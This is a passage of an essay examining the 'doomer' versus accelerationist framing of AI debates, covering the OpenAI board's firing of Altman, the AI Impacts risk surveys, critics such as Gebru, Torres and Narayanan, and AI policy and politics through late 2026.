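
Some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. In December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved various features in GPT-4, the company's next model. Toner asked for the documents and found that the panel hadn't approved the most controversial ones, which let users fine-tune the model for particular tasks and deploy it as a personal assistant. As McCauley left that meeting, an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review, and Altman hadn't mentioned it in many hours of briefings.

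The best-documented incident came in 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo. According to Sutskever's memos, Altman told Murati that the model didn't need safety approval, and cited the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When Murati checked with Kwon, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative told The New Yorker that it was "not a big deal". Murati has since described what appears to be the same episode in court, testifying that Altman falsely said the legal department had decided a new model could skip the deployment safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*).

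As far as Farrow and Marantz could find, none of these lapses caused a security crisis. The directors could object to them without thinking GPT-4 was about to kill anyone, just as an airline's board could fire a chief executive for misreporting inspections without expecting a crash. David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, made a similar point about GPT-4 Turbo. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he thought a board couldn't accept it if Altman had released the model without a review and falsely said none was needed, even if the model proved safe.

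Sutskever's worry, though, went beyond procedure to safety. He had once considered catastrophic risk legitimate but remote. As he came to believe that AGI was close, he told a staff meeting that within a few years basically everyone at the company would have to switch to safety work. He also told another director that Altman shouldn't have his "finger on the button". As he expected the technology to become more powerful, he grew less willing to tolerate dishonesty in the person running the company. He argued in his memos that Altman's conduct didn't create an environment in which OpenAI could build a safe AGI.

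Other people also made the connection. McCauley testified that the board had doubts about its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's alignment team with Sutskever, had e-mailed board members after GPT-4's release to complain that the company ranked safety third, behind product and revenue. During the crisis, Murati texted Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi".

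The board's actions after the firing are the best evidence for the factional reading. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. The Economist had just named Anthropic as a home for doomers. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about the idea of a merger. The talks came after the firing had started to go wrong, so they reveal little about why the board began it, but the directors were at least willing to consider handing OpenAI to a rival with a reputation for caution.

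Marantz's source was therefore right but incomplete. The board fired Altman because it didn't believe him. It doubted him on several safety matters, and safety was also why some directors cared so much about his honesty. WilmerHale's finding that the decision did not arise from product safety concerns can be literally true and still leave this out. A director with a p(doom) of zero could have voted to fire Altman on the same evidence, though perhaps with less urgency.

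### Who called it a coup

People with a stake in the outcome promoted the coup story. After the firing, Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". One of his advisers, the crisis-communications manager Chris Lehane, urged him to wage an aggressive social media campaign and has insisted that rogue effective altruists orchestrated the firing. Reid Hoffman, an OpenAI investor and Microsoft board member, had called around looking for embezzlement or sexual harassment and found nothing. He told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup."

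Hoffman's guess was understandable. A group of safety-minded directors had just fired a successful chief executive without naming an offence, and the board, on legal advice, had told the public almost nothing. The main difficulty for the theory is Murati, who provided much of the material against Altman but whose stated complaints were about management, and who then publicly supported his return. In testimony quoted by Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

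Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he spoke of "misunderstandings". Quartz (2026) reported that he called the firing an "incredible betrayal". He told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his tendency, especially early in his career, to be "too much of a conflict avoider". Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact, though this is evidence only about his behaviour toward the new board. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told The New Yorker that Altman is not a Machiavellian villain but gets so caught up in his own sales pitches that he believes them.

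Some of Altman's other defenders still attribute the affair to the divide between the camps. They described Sutskever and Amodei to The New Yorker as hysterical "doomers", or as people who had wanted Altman's job and failed to get it. The investor Ron Conway spoke of "fatalistic extremists" who had taken the safety pill "almost to a science-fiction level".

Farrow and Marantz also use "doomers" once in their own voice, but the terms "e/acc" and "accelerationist" do not appear in their investigation, and neither do Verdon and Andreessen. In their account, Altman got his job back with the help of investors, Microsoft and employees whose payouts depended on his return. These people had reasons to want him back that did not depend on accelerationist beliefs.

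## How accurate the two-camp picture is

The two networks are real, and they still describe each other much as they did in 2024. Marantz listed "psyops" among the insults accelerationists used for doomers. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) found many Twitter users making the same charge in September 2026. The doomer scene is also still active. In July 2026, a residency called Plz Don't Kill Us gathered people in Berkeley to make short videos, and one of its organizers works at MIRI. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, the organizers tried hard to keep fellows from posturing as doomers to impress their mentors, which suggests that "doomer" is a social identity as well as an opinion.

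The split Marantz describes is real, and Yudkowsky and Verdon clearly fall on opposite sides of it. The two-camp picture fits other people less well, including several in his article.

### People in the article who don't fit

Grimes played at the accelerationists' party despite disagreeing with its message. Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow* reported that by 2026 she was promoting Plz Don't Kill Us on TikTok. Her stated opinion seems to have stayed fairly steady, though the company she keeps has varied.

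Elon Musk is harder to place. Marantz reports that Musk's p(doom) is apparently twenty or thirty per cent, yet Musk has said that if someone is going to build AGI anyway, he might as well try to be first. This is the reasoning in Grace's game when the rival is certain to build. Nielsen told a story about a senior person at an AI startup whose p(doom) was fifty per cent, and who explained, "In the meantime, I get to have a nice house and car." Both combine a doomer's estimate with an accelerationist's behaviour, though Musk's reason is strategic and the other person's is material comfort.

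The combination may be common. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, Italiano (2026) reported his accusation that the labs believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade and are "gambling with our lives". One departing employee can't speak for thousands of colleagues, but if he is even roughly right, Nielsen's acquaintance is typical of the industry.

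Gary Marcus doubts that AI will cause human extinction, but he told Marantz that an incident killing one or two per cent of the population didn't sound implausible. That would be roughly 80 to 160 million people, but it wouldn't count toward his p(doom), which covers only extinction. Robin Hanson agrees with the accelerationists on how fast AI should be developed, but he has had friendly debates with the doomers for years, and his argument doesn't rely on a "thermodynamic God".

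It helps to separate what people expect from what they want done:

| | Wants AI companies to slow down or accept tighter rules | Wants them to press on |
|---|---|---|
| Takes extinction seriously | Yudkowsky, Bengio | Nielsen's acquaintance, Musk on some days |
| Doubts it | Marcus, Gebru | Verdon, Andreessen |

"Doomer" and "accelerationist" describe two of the four boxes. Many of the people running AI companies belong in a third, at the top right.

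### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

Marantz cites a survey by Grace's organisation as showing that about half of AI researchers thought the tools they were building "might cause civilization-wide destruction". This makes half the profession sound like her dinner guests. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published the third survey in the series, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. The questions were about future AI rather than the respondents' own tools, and they asked for probabilities:

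| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run results, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

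Marantz's "about half" is close to the share who put the chance at 10 per cent or more. That share was 48 per cent in 2022, on the question about extremely bad results, and between 38 and 51 per cent in 2023, depending on the question. His number is therefore sound, but he writes "might" without giving the threshold. Taken literally, "might" includes anyone who gives destruction any chance, and at least 64 per cent did.

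In the survey of AI researchers, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Just over two thirds of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to something like extinction. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. Marantz has no name for people who expect AI to go well but see at least a one-in-twenty chance that it will end humanity, although they are much more common among AI researchers than people who share Verdon's or Yudkowsky's views.

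AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic for humanity. About 35 per cent chose slower, 38 per cent faster and 27 per cent the current speed. Only 5 per cent chose "much slower" and 16 per cent "much faster", fewer than one might expect if researchers really came in two camps. Respondents had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they weren't choosing speed for fear of a rival. The survey also found that 70 per cent wanted society to give safety research higher priority than it had. Even if that group included everyone who preferred a slower pace, about a third of researchers wanted more safety work without wanting a slowdown.

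None of these figures deserves much trust as a forecast. The group asked about extinction through loss of control gave higher numbers than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. They expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a mathematical problem like those in the Millennium Prize, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, came after three. Their views may have changed a lot since the survey. Still, it is a much better guide to the spread of opinion in 2023 than a series of dinners in Berkeley.

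*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of the audience at a Harvard event, shows how much estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the researchers who had answered a similar question. Differences in wording and date may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be worried about it already.

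Some survey evidence does support a division into two groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Many had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, so part of the disagreement may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Still, someone who sees AI as a tool may not want to build it as fast as possible.

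### One ideology or two

Gebru told Marantz that the people selling utopia and doom get their money from the same billionaires. She and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for the beliefs they think these people share. It stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism, which aims to re-engineer human beings, to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

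In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres argues that the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists is a "family dispute". On a five-foot-square map of ideologies, Torres would put the two about an inch apart, and both about three feet from AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as worker exploitation and biased algorithms. Longtermists want to maximize value and Verdon wants to maximize the use of energy, but both goals lead to a vast civilisation spread across space. Verdon thinks longtermists are too attached to humanity in its present form. Torres disagrees, quoting Toby Ord's warning that keeping humanity as it is forever might "squander our legacy".

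Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, is more interested in who benefits. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, she argues that both movements assume a superpowerful AGI is coming soon, and that arguing about whether it will cure all disease or turn us into paperclips leaves less time for underpaid data workers or artists whose rights are eroding. A column in Prospect gives an example that doesn't depend on AGI. An analysis of 15 million websites used to train AI found that American and British sources were heavily represented, and AI systems will pass on this bias whether or not they ever threaten anyone's life.

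The doomers can accept much of this and still say that the dispute is real. Torres admits that the differences, which include whether AGI might kill everyone and whether governments should step in, are "not trivial". People equally keen to build AGI can still disagree about whether it is safe, and everyone it would affect has reason to care who is right. White's point about who profits doesn't settle that question. Clara Collier, who edits the AI safety scene's house magazine, *Asterisk*, told Marantz that the accelerationists' complaints about her side were fair but "not necessarily an argument proving us wrong", a reply that could also be made to White.

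Torres places the two camps an inch apart on a map of visions of the future, but the distance also depends on what the map measures. On a map of who wants governments to restrain AI companies, White would be fairly near the doomers and a long way from Verdon. The critics are right that Marantz gives their position only two sentences, and they may soon be harder to overlook. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) describes talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an anti-TESCREAL institute.

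### Normal technology and defensive technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the shared premise more directly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may matter as much as electricity did but will spread about as slowly. After a method is invented, someone has to turn it into useful products, and then people and institutions have to reorganise around them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

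They also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it, and think companies and regulators will have many chances to withhold that power. They would therefore prepare society to absorb failures. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted developers because they think this would concentrate power and make everyone more vulnerable. Verdon would agree about the concentration of power, but he wants machines to succeed humans, which they don't expect to happen any time soon.

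AI has since become capable faster than most people expected, as its progress in mathematics shows. Adoption can still lag far behind invention, so this doesn't refute the argument that adoption will be slow. But that argument now depends more on the claim that institutions will keep slowing adoption, and that claim is weakest inside the AI companies, where the people who build a new system can start using it the same day.

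Vitalik Buterin takes the danger more seriously than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but he thinks some technologies should advance faster than others. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" stands mainly for "defensive". He wants to accelerate technologies that help people protect themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, so that society is sturdier when more dangerous ones arrive. Just over a year later, he suggested that governments might need a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. That is an unusual position for an accelerationist, but he still calls himself a techno-optimist.

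It is hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An AI that finds security holes in software helps both the people who fix them and the people who break in. Even so, Buterin shows that someone can want both much more technology and an emergency brake.

### Money, memes and politics since 2024

Marantz wrote in 2024 that accelerationists seemed to have "money and memetic energy on their side", whatever the merits of their arguments. As evidence of the money, he cited a report, celebrated by Verdon, that Altman hoped to raise five to seven trillion dollars for a chip company. But Altman had also called for regulation, and Torres thought he still partly belonged to the safety camp. People were putting a great deal of money into building AI, but they weren't necessarily backing Verdon.

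Politics then favored the builders for about two years. In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz backed Donald Trump for president. That September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the most expensive models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. Later that year Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz wrote that doomers had been "pushed to the fringes".

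The fight over SB 1047 was messier than the two-camp picture suggests. Musk supported the bill, and Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed it. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models and might miss dangers from smaller ones, which isn't an accelerationist argument, and a year later he signed a narrower safety law. Trump's victory didn't give the investors a settled policy either. *marc andreessen*, a collection of Techdirt posts about the investor by Masnick and Bode, includes a June 2026 piece in which Masnick says that Trump was by then "shutting down AI" and that Andreessen and Horowitz had really wanted access and power. Masnick is a hostile critic, but he is right that they spent part of their 2024 podcast complaining that Joe Biden wouldn't meet them.

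Some of the memetic energy in this debate is now paid for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a drive by some in AI safety to sponsor social media posts and work with influencers such as the YouTuber Hank Green. The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme for creators, chose 11 people from more than 150 applicants for its first cohort, according to *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. Johnston says that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the backlash, but acknowledges that the groups warning about AI are also well funded. It is no longer clear which side has the better memes, or whether either side's memes are spontaneous.

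By late 2026 Marantz's judgement looked out of date. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse.

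These are strange steps for the winners of an argument about acceleration to take, but they are also small. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

The November midterms were a clearer setback for the industry. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but that AI had not decided many races. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Doomers have wanted rules like these for years, but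 the act doesn't restrict what companies can build.

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) found candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. These concerns are closer to White's than to Yudkowsky's, so this was not a victory for the doomers. The "normies" whom Marantz left out of his story had joined the debate with their own complaints.

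McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, describes the debate as "not a clash between two opposing sides" but one among many. The people pictured with the guide include Gebru, Amodei, Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon and Hinton both signed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree it can be built safely, though they presumably agree on little else.

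Sorting people into camps is even less useful when their actions change while their beliefs stay much the same. Altman's defenders called Amodei a doomer, but no one could have predicted from that label that he would spend years building some of the most powerful AI in the world, or from that work that he would delay the next model until January.
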